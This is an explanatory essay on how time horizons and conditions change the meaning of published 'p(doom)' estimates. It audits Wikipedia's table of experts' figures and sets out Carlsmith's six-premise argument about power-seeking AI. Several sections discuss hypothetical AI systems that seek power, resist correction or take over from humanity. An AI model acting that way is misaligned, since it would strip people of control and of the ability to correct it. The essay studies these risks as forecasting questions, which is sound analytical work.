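# Time horizons and conditions in estimates of AI catastrophe

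## What an AI doom figure leaves unsaid

"P(doom)" is an informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People give it as a single percentage, and public lists show the percentages of named researchers, executives and writers side by side. Each percentage depends on the period within which the catastrophe has to happen and on the events the speaker takes for granted, but people often leave these unstated.

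Suppose that Ana and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Ana means the overall chance by 2100, which allows for the possibility that nobody ever builds a dangerous system. Ben means the chance of catastrophe given artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable human work. He also thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. His figures therefore imply at most a 10% chance that AGI causes a catastrophe this century, half of Ana's figure for AI catastrophe overall. The chance is lower than 10% if AGI might arrive in the 2090s and do its damage after 2100.

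Both numbers are subjective probabilities. Each measures one person's confidence, and neither comes from counting past cases. The rules of probability allow Ana and Ben to start from different numbers, but require each person's own numbers to be consistent with one another.

Isaac King's *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, an introduction for sceptics, opens with a common objection to figures like p(doom), the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe: you just made that number up. The objection is partly right. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and each estimate reflects one person's views on questions such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) will be. But even a guess can have consequences for the same person's other estimates, and most of what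 follows is about those consequences.

### What people mean by the term

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed some of the things people have in mind:

- the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years
- the chance that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years
- the chance that we die shortly after AGI, assuming AGI
- the chance that we die shortly after superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field), assuming superintelligence

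King thinks there are about ten more. A footnote adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us, and that many people also use the term for nuclear war and climate change.

These meanings involve different disputes, and King names three: whether large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can become AGI; whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence; and whether superintelligence would be hard to align. King does not pair the disputes with the meanings, but the pairing is easy. Someone who says 2% for the next ten years may just doubt that language models lead to AGI. The same person could say 70% given superintelligence, because they agree that alignment is hard. If they debated someone whose 70% is a ten-year figure, the two would argue about alignment even though they agree on it.

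King concludes that people worried about AI should drop the term "p(doom)". Much of the argument is about rhetoric, namely that the term has become a badge of group membership and that explicit probabilities put off a general audience. The complaint that the term is ambiguous is separate, and people can address it more easily by stating what their number covers.

The meaning of p(doom) also varies outside social media arguments. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) say the term typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. They use p(doom|TAI) for extinction following the arrival of transformative AI, which they define as machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans. *quick polls on agi doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines plain P(doom) as the probability of doom given AGI. P(doom) figures from the two texts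 therefore shouldn't be treated as estimates of the same thing.

### Horizons and conditions

A time horizon is the period within which the catastrophe must happen for the estimate to count it. A calendar horizon ends on a fixed date. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses 2070, because Carlsmith wanted to keep in mind that many readers, or their children, should expect to live to see whether the claims prove right or wrong. A rolling horizon runs from the day of the statement, as in "the next 100 years". An arrival-based horizon starts when developers build a particular kind of AI, as King's "shortly afterwards" does. Some estimates, like the one King attributes to Fridman, have no horizon.

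| Horizon | Example, stated in December 2026 | Deadline if AGI arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | "by 2100" | 2100 |
| Rolling | "in the next 100 years" | 2126 |
| Arrival-based | "within 10 years of AGI" | 2055 |
| None | "ever" | no deadline |

A horizon with a fixed end date gets shorter as time passes, while "the next 100 years" is always the same length. "By 2100" covered 80 years in 2020 and covers 74 now, so a person whose view of the danger has not changed may reasonably give a lower estimate today.

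Conditions are the events that an estimate assumes. The most common is that AGI exists. Superintelligence is a stronger condition, since AGI might arrive without it. Some estimates assume that the technology arrives by a certain date, as in "given AGI by 2070". The definition of the assumed technology matters too. AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will presumably come before AI that beats humans at every valuable task, and the probability of catastrophe given the first may differ from the probability given the second.

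The most easily overlooked condition is that no catastrophe has happened earlier. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, defines the hazard rate as the probability of catastrophe in a particular month, given that none has happened before then. Someone who puts the risk in the 2060s at 10% may likewise mean the risk if the world reaches 2060 without a catastrophe. If the same person gives even odds of getting that far, the 2060s add only 5 percentage points to the total risk from today.

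### From a conditional figure to an unconditional one

Write D for a catastrophe by 2100 and A for the arrival of AGI by 2100. The probability of D given A, written P(D|A), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that this ratio often serves as the definition of conditional probability. Every catastrophe by 2100 happens either in a world with AGI by then or in a world without it, and adding the two cases gives the law of total probability:

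P(D) = P(D|A) × P(A) + P(D|not A) × P(not A)

For Ben, the first product is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%, assuming any catastrophe would come before the deadline. The second depends on the risk from weaker AI in a world without AGI, which Ben has not mentioned. If he puts that risk at 2%, the second product is 0.02 × 0.50, or 1%, and his unconditional figure is 11%.

People disagree about whether that second product should be above zero. Growiec and Prettner set it to zero by assuming that AI poses no existential risk if transformative AI does not arrive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that AI can become hard to control without surpassing humans in every field, provided that people deploy it widely enough or connect it to consequential decisions. They also argue that people can do severe harm by misusing systems that have little autonomy. These arguments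 are a reason to doubt that the product is zero, but Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probabilities, so their paper doesn't help estimate the actual value.

The formula also works in the other direction. Ana has not said what her figure would be given AGI, but her 20% puts a ceiling on it. A catastrophe together with AGI cannot be more probable than a catastrophe of any sort, so

P(D|A) ≤ P(D) / P(A)

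If Ana puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 50%, her figure given AGI can be at most 40%. If she puts that chance at 80%, the ceiling falls to 25%. If she puts it at 10%, dividing her 20% by 10% gives 200%, so the ceiling doesn't constrain her figure. How far her figure falls below the ceiling depends on the risk she assigns to a world without AGI. If she shares Ben's estimates of a 50% chance of AGI and a 2% risk without it, her figure given AGI is 38%, nearly twice Ben's, although both of them said 20%.

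The ceiling is most useful for low estimates. Someone who gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 50% chance of AGI by 2100 can give at most a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 given AGI by 2100. Giving 5% would be incoherent, however good the arguments for each number. Both estimates must come from the same person, since dividing one forecaster's probability of catastrophe by another's probability of AGI gives a ceiling that applies to neither of them. The deadline must also be the same throughout. A person might well think that AGI will arrive in 2090 and prove fatal in 2120, which is consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

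Two people can give nearly the same p(doom) but disagree about how dangerous transformative AI would be once it arrived. Growiec and Prettner calculate p(doom) from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, that it then takes over the main decisions, that it is misaligned if it does, and that an initially aligned system later goes wrong and resists correction. Setting all four to 50% gives a p(doom) of 19%, while setting them to 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives 20%. Assuming that transformative AI has arrived means dividing each total by its arrival probability, which raises the first to about 38% and leaves the second at 20%. Growiec and Prettner stress that the inputs are their own illustrations, and they know of no expert who has estimated all four. Readers therefore cannot tell from a published figure of about 20% which of these sets of assumptions, if either,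 produced it.

### Adding the dates

Treating AGI as something that either arrives by 2100 or does not hides a good deal, because AGI in 2030 leaves seventy years for things to go wrong before the deadline and AGI in 2098 leaves two. The remedy is to split the century by arrival date. For each year, take the chance that AGI first arrives in that year and multiply it by the chance that, if it does, catastrophe follows before the deadline. Add up the products. Then add the chance of a catastrophe in a world where AGI has not arrived by the deadline. With T for the deadline and t for the year of arrival:

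P(D by T) = Σ P(AGI arrives in t) × P(D by T | AGI arrives in t) + P(no AGI by T) × P(D by T | no AGI by T)

where the sum runs over every year t up to T.

The arrival probabilities make up a person's arrival distribution, and some people publish theirs. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. To see the formula at work, join this distribution to an invented rule (not Alexander's view) on which AGI brings a 20% risk in all, spread evenly over the 20 years after it arrives, at one percentage point a year. Take the middle of each window as its arrival date, put the earliest quarter in 2027, and leave out any risk without AGI. For a deadline of 2050:

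| AGI arrives | Chance | Years left before 2050 | Catastrophe by 2050, given that arrival | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 25% | 23 | 20% | 5.0% |
| 2028–2034 | 25% | 19 | 19% | 4.75% |
| 2035–2045 | 25% | 10 | 10% | 2.5% |
| After 2045 or never | 25% | 4 at most | 4% at most | 1% at most |

The total by 2050 is between 12% and 13%. Moving the deadline to 2030 lowers it to just under 1%, because only the earliest AGI arrival dates leave any time for a catastrophe, and they leave about three years. So the same person, without changing any beliefs, could answer "20%", "12%" or "under 1%", depending on whether the question was about the risk if AGI arrives, the risk by 2050 or the risk by 2030. Somebody who accepted the same 20% but was sure that AGI would come in the 2060s would give zero for 2050. These two people disagree only about when AGI will arrive, but if their 2050 figures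 were quoted without the date, they would seem to disagree about how dangerous it is.

Under the invented rule, an early AGI is exactly as dangerous as a late one, but the formula does not require this. A forecaster may think that a later arrival leaves more time to prepare or, as Carlsmith observes, that timing affects how much evidence present-day systems give about future ones. The chance of catastrophe then varies with t, so the arrival distribution affects both how much time is left and how high that chance is.

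### Why a century of risk does not divide into decades

There is a much quicker way to move between horizons, and it is tempting because it needs only one number. Take a 10% risk over 100 years and assume that the yearly risk never changes. Ten equal decades must together leave a 90% chance of survival, so each decade leaves the tenth root of 0.9, about 0.9895. That is a risk of roughly 1% per decade, or 0.1% per year. In general, a probability p over a period T becomes, over a period t,

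p′ = 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

Medical researchers use this formula routinely. *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries*, a review of tooth decay in children, uses it to put studies with different cycle lengths on a common time frame. The review states that the formula assumes a hazard that stays constant over time and events that occur independently of earlier ones. A constant hazard may be a tolerable approximation for tooth decay, but it is a strange one for a technology that does not yet exist, because it puts as much risk in the decade before the technology arrives as in the decade after.

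Gan converts a changing hazard into a probability by adding up the hazard over the whole period to get a total, H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. Because the probability depends only on H, readers can't recover the timing of the hazard from it. A 10% probability over a century corresponds to an H of about 0.105, whether that hazard is spread over the hundred years or concentrated in two.

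There are reasons to expect the risk to be unevenly spread over time. Gan's scenario borrows a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts a 75% risk in the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Whether or not 75% is right, someone who expected the risk to be concentrated in those 18 months, and expected them to fall in the 2050s, would put hardly any risk on the 2030s. Spreading their estimate for the whole century evenly across the decades would therefore overstate the risk they see in the 2030s.

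The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk explains the difference in shape. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up with time spent in some condition. A step risk comes from the move into a new condition, however long the move takes. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *state vs step risk* calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Gan's model contains both. A deployed system poses a risk every month it runs, and training a stronger one poses a risk each time. Slowing development adds months of risk from deployed systems but doesn't change the risk from each training. The constant-rate formula suits a pure state risk and becomes less accurate as more of the danger comes from the step.

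The error is larger when a short-horizon estimate is scaled up. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI very soon and gives an 8% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years. At a constant rate, 8% a decade compounds to 57% over a century. But if the forecaster thinks the danger lies in the transition to AGI and mostly passes once people have survived it, their estimate for the century might be 10%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) addresses the same difficulty in forecasts of pandemics and offers a better conversion. Its model has a period of heightened danger, with an annual risk while it lasts and a constant annual chance that it ends. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk is 1% and that each year that passes safely brings a 9% chance that the danger ends permanently. The risk is then about 6.5% in the first decade and 10% over the century, whereas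 the constant-rate formula would convert the same 10% to 1% for the first decade. A single forecast cannot determine both how dangerous the period is and how long it lasts, so the method uses forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 together. For AI, the start of the period is also uncertain, so the conversion again requires the arrival distribution.

The assumption of constant risk fails for estimates with no time horizon. Growiec and Prettner point out that under any constant hazard above zero, eventual extinction is certain, and humanity's expected lifespan is one divided by the hazard. At the roughly 0.1% a year found above, that is somewhat under a thousand years. Anyone who gives 10% for all future time must therefore believe that the yearly risk falls toward zero, quickly enough that the risks for all years add up to a finite total.

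### Longer horizons and added conditions

If a person's estimates obey the axioms of probability, lengthening the horizon cannot lower the probability of catastrophe, because every catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100. The probability may stay level if the person thinks the danger will be over by 2050. This holds for estimates made at one moment, with the same definition of catastrophe and the same condition. A person who said 15% for 2050 last year and says 12% for 2100 today has changed their mind, which they can do without violating those axioms.

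Adding a condition excludes some possible futures and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the estimate depends on which futures are excluded. Ben's overall figure was 11%. It rises to 20% given AGI by 2100 and falls to 2% given no AGI by then. If half of Ben's 11 percentage points lay before 2050 and the world reached that year without a catastrophe, the figure for the rest of the century would be 5.8%.

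If the condition changes along with the horizon, a coherent forecaster can give a lower probability for a later deadline. Suppose Cara gives a 30% chance of catastrophe by 2050 given AGI by 2050, and a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 given AGI by 2100. These figures are consistent if she thinks early AGI is far more dangerous than late AGI. For example, she might think AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 40% chance of arriving between then and 2100, with a 32% risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it arrives early and an 8% risk if it arrives late. Because the two periods are equally likely, the risk given AGI by 2100 is the average of 32% and 8%, which is 20%. Without the conditions, and ignoring any risk in a world without AGI, her probability of catastrophe rises from 12% by 2050 to 16% by 2100, as it should.

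The rule also does not rank a horizon measured from AGI's arrival against one set by a calendar date. If AGI arrives in 2095 and the catastrophe follows in 2103, it counts under "within 10 years of AGI" but not under "by 2100". If AGI arrives in 2040 and the catastrophe comes in 2070, it counts only under "by 2100". Neither period contains the other, so a person may coherently give the higher figure to either one, depending on when they expect AGI and how soon afterwards they expect the catastrophe.

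## Wikipedia's list of p(doom) figures

Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has a table that lists a percentage for each of 39 people. Many run AI companies or do AI research, but the table also includes journalists, a live streamer and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. The percentages range from 0%, for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, to 99.999999%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

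The count below groups the rows by whether the row or its footnote gives a time horizon for the catastrophe, a condition about AI, both or neither. Thirteen rows have a footnote, and six of those footnotes give a horizon, a condition or both.

| What the row or its footnote gives | Rows | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon only | 3 | the software engineer known as 15 (by 2100); Evan Hubinger (within a decade of 2026); Roman Yampolskiy (within 100 years) |
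| Condition only | 2 | Geoffrey Irving (if superintelligence exists); Holden Karnofsky (if transformative AI comes very soon) |
| Both | 1 | Paul Christiano (within 10 years of building powerful AI) |
| Neither | 33 | everyone else |

Christiano's period starts when people build powerful AI, and his figure is counted here as conditional on that happening. A stricter reader could move his row to the top line, but 33 of the 39 rows (85%) would still have neither a horizon nor a condition.

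The other seven footnotes mostly concern how to read the number. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis are both listed at ">0%", based on remarks in which Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously" and Hassabis called it "worth researching really carefully". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 5–50% depends on the definition of doom. The footnote for Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, records a rise from about 20% two years earlier. Only Yoshua Bengio's footnote includes a period that extends into the future, but it applies to the arrival of human-level AI, so the row still counts as having no horizon for the catastrophe.

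Some of the 33 people have named a period that the table leaves out. For Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, the table gives 10–20% as an all-things-considered view and more than 50% as an independent impression, formed before allowing for what others think, both without a deadline. But according to a quotation in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), Hinton would tell governments that there is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. Toby Ord's 10% also has no deadline in the table, but Growiec and Prettner say it covers the period to 2100. The count therefore reflects only what the table includes, which is less than the speakers have said.

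### Checking the rows against their sources

Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned and accused AI labs in a public post of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied in support. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the reply, in which Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Wikipedia's table gives both the probability and the time horizon correctly.

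Readers of press coverage could easily miss the ten-year horizon of Hubinger's estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports it, but only after an introduction that gives odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" with no time period. Twelve days later, The Irish Times published *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). If that 10% is Hubinger's, as the timing suggests, the headline shortened the horizon by about six years. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over the decade from September 2026 would come to about 3.4% by the start of 2030. Hubinger may think the risk comes early or late in the decade, but "over 10% by 2036" does not imply "10% by 2030".

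Irving's row needs a correction, or at least a second entry. The table gives 50%, conditional on superintelligence existing, and cites a post on X. Earlier that month, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The essay's figure has no "if", so it reads as an unconditional estimate. In the same sentence, Irving says that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. That is a period for action, not a deadline by which the deaths must occur.

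The table gives Karnofsky's numbers and condition correctly but is misleading about what the numbers represent. Karnofsky, formerly executive director of the funder Open Philanthropy, was writing in 2022 about a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon. In the passage quoted in the footnote, Karnofsky expressed little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. So 10–90% is the range of other people's answers that Karnofsky was prepared to take seriously, not necessarily Karnofsky's own uncertainty. It also concerns takeover, which people might survive. The row doesn't include Karnofsky's probability that transformative AI would in fact come very soon.

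In 2023, Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%. According to the footnote, the inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so if Bengio multiplied them, another factor must have lowered the result to 20%, perhaps the chance that such an attack fails.

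These inputs make Bengio's row more useful than most. By the ceiling rule, Bengio's probability of catastrophe given human-level AI by 2033 could be at most 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. It would be 40% if all the risk came from human-level AI that arrived within the decade, and lower if some came from later arrivals or weaker systems. The decade limits only when the AI arrives, and the footnote doesn't make clear whether the 20% includes later catastrophes, such as one in 2045 caused by human-level AI that arrived in 2032. An older copy of the table gives Bengio 50%, which matches the arrival estimate and may be that estimate mistaken for the conclusion.

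### Two problems with dates

A rolling horizon needs a starting date, but nine of the 39 rows are undated. One is Yampolskiy's, whose footnote gives "within the next 100 years". Readers can tell that this period ends around 2124 only from the references, which are from 2024.

The row also combines two statements. The lower figure, 99.9%, comes from press coverage of a podcast interview. The upper figure comes from a post on X that, as quoted in the table's reference, puts Yampolskiy "at 99.999999%" and gives no time period. *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*, from the technology site TweakTown, also reports the upper figure without a time period, and its description of doom includes AI enslaving people as well as ending humanity. The footnote about 100 years should therefore not be applied to the whole range without further evidence. The two figures imply very different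 chances of survival, one in a thousand and one in a hundred million.

The list gives the wrong date for the estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. It dates his figure of about 5–50% to 23 May 2025, but that is the day a Wikipedia editor retrieved the source, a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong. The estimate therefore appears to date from a time when hundreds of millions of people were already using today's language models, although Legg made it long before those models existed.

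If a forecaster in 2011 had given a figure for the next ten years, the period would have ended in 2021. Under the table's date it would run from 2025 to 2035, so a forecast that had expired without a catastrophe would look like a current warning. The error is milder for a figure covering the next 100 years, since the end moves from 2111 to 2125, but the forecaster would also have had to remove any probability assigned to the fourteen years that had passed safely. A calendar horizon such as 2100 avoids the moving deadline, but the figure may still be out of date because the forecaster may have changed their mind about AI since 2011.

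### Irving's 50% beside Hubinger's "over 10%"

In the table, Hubinger's figure has a deadline but no condition, and Irving's has the reverse. One way to compare them is to work out what someone who accepts both must believe about the arrival of superintelligence.

Write q for the chance that superintelligence arrives by September 2036, and f for the share of its fatal outcomes that also happen by then. If superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, the person's ten-year figure is

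P(extinction by 2036) = q × 0.50 × f

leaving out any risk from weaker AI. This is over 10% whenever q × f is over 20%.

If superintelligence would kill everyone almost at once, f is close to 1, and any arrival chance above 20% makes the two figures compatible. The arrival chance has to be above 40% if half of the fatal outcomes would come after the deadline, and above 80% if three quarters would. Someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 can't accept both figures unless they think weaker AI adds enough risk, because superintelligence accounts for at most 5% of risk over the ten years.

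Irving seems to be well above the threshold. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewer Tom Reed described Irving's "modal expectation" as full-blown superintelligence within two to three years, and Irving agreed. He later acknowledged that it could take 10 years and said he hoped for 10 or 20. Reed's notes date the recording to 29 June 2026, about three months before the TIME essay.

A modal expectation is the single most likely outcome, and it fixes no probability. For illustration, put 40% on arrival in the first three years, 35% on the seven years after that and 25% on later or never. Suppose too that 90% of the fatal outcomes from the early arrivals, and 60% of those from the next group, would happen before September 2036. Then

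P(extinction by 2036) = 0.50 × (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.60) = 28.5%

A person with these beliefs could truthfully say "50% if superintelligence exists" to one interviewer and "over 10% within the next decade" to another. The table would list that person at 50% or at ">10%", depending on which answer an editor found.

Hubinger's arrival beliefs do not appear in the reply, and quite different ones fit it. Each row below describes someone who could honestly have written it, assuming that any catastrophe follows soon after superintelligence arrives:

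| Chance of superintelligence by 2036 | Chance of extinction if it arrives by then | Ten-year figure | Danger of superintelligence, beside Irving's 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 18% | much higher |
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% | the same |
| 80% | 15% | 12% | much lower |

Sorting the column puts Irving above Hubinger, but it would put all three of these people below Irving, including the one who thinks superintelligence is almost certainly fatal. Someone who gives 50% given superintelligence, and only a 5% chance of superintelligence by 2036, would rank above Hubinger. That person's ten-year risk would be at most 2.5%, a quarter of the lowest figure Hubinger could mean. "Over 10%" is also only a lower limit, so Hubinger's estimate could be 11% or 60%, but sorting requires a single number.

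In the TIME essay's version, 50% is the overall probability, and every death counted comes from smarter-than-human AI. The probability given such AI is therefore 50% divided by the chance that developers ever build it. If that chance is 90%, the conditional figure is about 56%. In the table's version, 50% is the conditional figure, so the same 90% chance gives an overall figure of 45%. The missing "if" thus matters little to someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence is coming, but a reader who gives superintelligence a 40% chance and accepts Irving's 50% as conditional has an overall figure of only 20%.

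The unconditional version is also compatible with Hubinger's if more than 10 of its 50 percentage points fall before September 2036, which someone who expects superintelligence in two or three years might well believe. Irving also says that the 50% is not meant to be precise and that it reflects unsettled fundamental debates. Someone just as worried as Irving could give 30% or 70%.

### The same figures in research papers

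Researchers now use lists like Wikipedia's in academic work, where a number can lose whatever context it had. Growiec and Prettner use a four-step formula that gives nearly the same p(doom) from different assumptions. They match nine scenarios to estimates on a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. For example, they pair Bengio's 20% with the scenario that sets every step to 50%, and the 10–25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with one in which transformative AI is certain to arrive.

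Their method for calibrating p(doom) requires the four probabilities and a time horizon T, the period within which AI brings about the threat. But their table of scenarios has a column for each probability and none for T. They read p(doom) as extinction this century, which would set T = 2100 for every row, but the list doesn't show that the people on it meant that.

Bengio's 20% figure shows how an unstated time horizon can make nearly a twofold difference to how dangerous transformative AI is assumed to be. In Bengio's scenario, Growiec and Prettner set the chance that transformative AI arrives to 50%, as their own illustration. Bengio's 2023 inputs included a similar figure, a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade. If the horizon is a decade, a total of 20% requires the other three steps to lead to catastrophe 40% of the time once the AI arrives. If the horizon is 2100 and the chance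 of arrival is therefore 90%, the same total requires only about 22%.

The definition of the catastrophe changes as well. Bengio's second input included people turning AI against humanity, whereas Growiec and Prettner consider only AI takeover and exclude deliberate misuse. Hinton's place depends on which of his two published figures is used. Growiec and Prettner pair him with a 48% scenario, which is close to his independent impression. His all-things-considered estimate of 10–20% would have placed him with Elon Musk, whose scenario comes to 15%.

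None of this undermines the paper's main argument. Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for faster growth, and how much that planner should pay to remove the risk. They answer with their economic model, not the list, and decline to predict the true p(doom). However, they give Legg's figure in a footnote in the present tense, as what Legg "quotes", so a reader of the April 2026 revision cannot tell that it dates from 2011.

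*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of dangers from AI, lists twelve people's figures in an appendix, with Wikipedia and PauseAI among its sources. It is more explicit about the missing horizons, warning below the list that many experts give no timeframe, which makes comparison difficult. It also warns that definitions of doom differ. But it offers no way to adjust the figures and includes none of the periods and conditions that do exist. It omits the hundred-year period for Yampolskiy's 99.9% and Christiano's ten-year period. It lists Karnofsky at 50%, the midpoint of 10–90%, which would turn a statement about which views are reasonable into a personal forecast, and it leaves out the condition that transformative AI comes very soon.

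The experts are therefore only partly to blame for the missing time periods. Some never named a period, and only they can supply one. In other cases, such as the Hubinger row, a compiler left out a period the expert had given, and anyone can restore it by checking the cited source.

### Do the figures show rough levels of concern?

A defender of these lists could reply that nobody reads them as calibrated forecasts. Horizons and conditions might move a figure by a factor of two or three, but LeCun's "<0.01%" and Yudkowsky's ">95%" are so far apart that the difference must mean something. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues more modestly that even subjective estimates are useful for setting priorities, and that the weight knowledgeable people give to catastrophe is a reason not to dismiss it as science fiction.

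The list supports fairly well the modest claim that many prominent people have put a substantial number on some version of the risk. In 24 of the 39 rows, even the lowest number is 10% or more. Missing deadlines cannot make all those figures trivial, because a longer horizon cannot lower an unconditional probability. Missing conditions could reduce some of them, because a 50% risk given superintelligence is compatible with a small overall risk. The list does not support a stronger claim, because it collects people who have said something quotable about p(doom) rather than a sample of experts.

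Ranking people by concern is harder to defend, and the six classified rows allow some tests. The ranking holds up most clearly for Hubinger and the engineer known as 15. 15 gives less than 1% for human extinction due to AI by 2100, while Hubinger gives over 10% for extinction by 2036. Extinction by 2036 would also count as extinction by 2100, so Hubinger's figure for 2100 must be over 10% as well. Comparing the two at 2100 can only widen a gap that is already at least tenfold, so the list sorts them in the right order.

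The comparison with Irving's conditional 50% again depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive. If superintelligence would do its damage before 2100, a person could accept both 15's figure and Irving's by giving it less than a 2% chance of arriving this century. That does not appear to be 15's view. The post behind the estimate bases it on the expectation that people will always find ways to intervene, even as AI gets much more advanced. This explanation reveals a disagreement about danger that the percentage alone could not show.

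Hubinger's figure of more than 10% by 2036 is far from Yampolskiy's 99.9% within a century, but one person could hold both views if they expected most of the danger after the 2030s. Yampolskiy's figure is harder to reconcile with Irving's 50% given superintelligence. If catastrophe requires superintelligence, a 99.9% chance overall implies at least a 99.9% chance given superintelligence, and no belief about its arrival can reduce that to 50%.

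These cases suggest that extreme figures are more informative than moderate ones, though not equally at both ends. A very high unconditional figure also holds for any longer period, while a very low one holds only for its own period and shorter ones. The table gives no period for LeCun's low figure or the asteroid comparison that accompanies it. If he meant the next ten years, we could infer little from it about the rest of the century.

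The column has 29 other rows besides the four at 1% or below, the four at 90% or above and the two that say only ">0%". The gaps between neighbouring figures in these 29 rows are often small enough that different deadlines could explain them. The journalist Casey Newton is at 5% and Bengio at 20%. Newton may be less worried than Bengio, or he may have been estimating the risk over the next ten years and agree with Bengio about the next fifty.

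## The superforecasters who answered both 1% and 6%

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He gave a deadline and a probability for each step of the argument, so readers can see how the estimate changes if they assume some steps have already happened.

A group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, later worked through the same steps and gave 1%. In the same project they gave 6% to a similar-sounding catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070.

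### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith deliberately set this standard below AGI and warns that some systems meeting it might not be very threatening.

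The argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

- **Timelines (65%):** it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
- **Incentives (80%):** there are strong incentives to build them.
- **Alignment difficulty (40%):** it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
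- **High-impact failures (65%):** some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
- **Disempowerment (40%):** the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- **Catastrophe (95%):** this loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation.

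Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%. To assume that the timelines premise is true, divide by 0.65, which gives 7.9%. To assume the incentives premise as well, divide by 0.80 again, which gives 9.9%. So the same beliefs produce 5%, 8% or 10%, depending on where the reader starts.

The 8% estimate is conditional on people being *able* to build APS systems by 2070, whether or not they have built them, and covers only catastrophes that happen by then. Carlsmith notes that the numbers would be higher with a later date, or on the assumption that sufficiently advanced systems exist.

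Carlsmith called the estimate unstable and said it moved between about 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. Low-end inputs for the premises gave a total of about 1%, and high-end inputs gave about 40%. Carlsmith would also have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

In May 2022 Carlsmith revised the total to over 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Expecting AI sooner could explain only part of the increase, because raising the timelines premise to 100% and leaving the other five unchanged would have brought the product only to 7.9%. Carlsmith must therefore have raised at least one later premise or allowed more for scenarios that the six premises don't cover.

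### Good Judgment's reviews

The superforecasters worked with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The FTX Future Fund, which had its own prize question about the risk given AGI by 2070, started the project in 2022. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the review of his work through a $231,000 contract.

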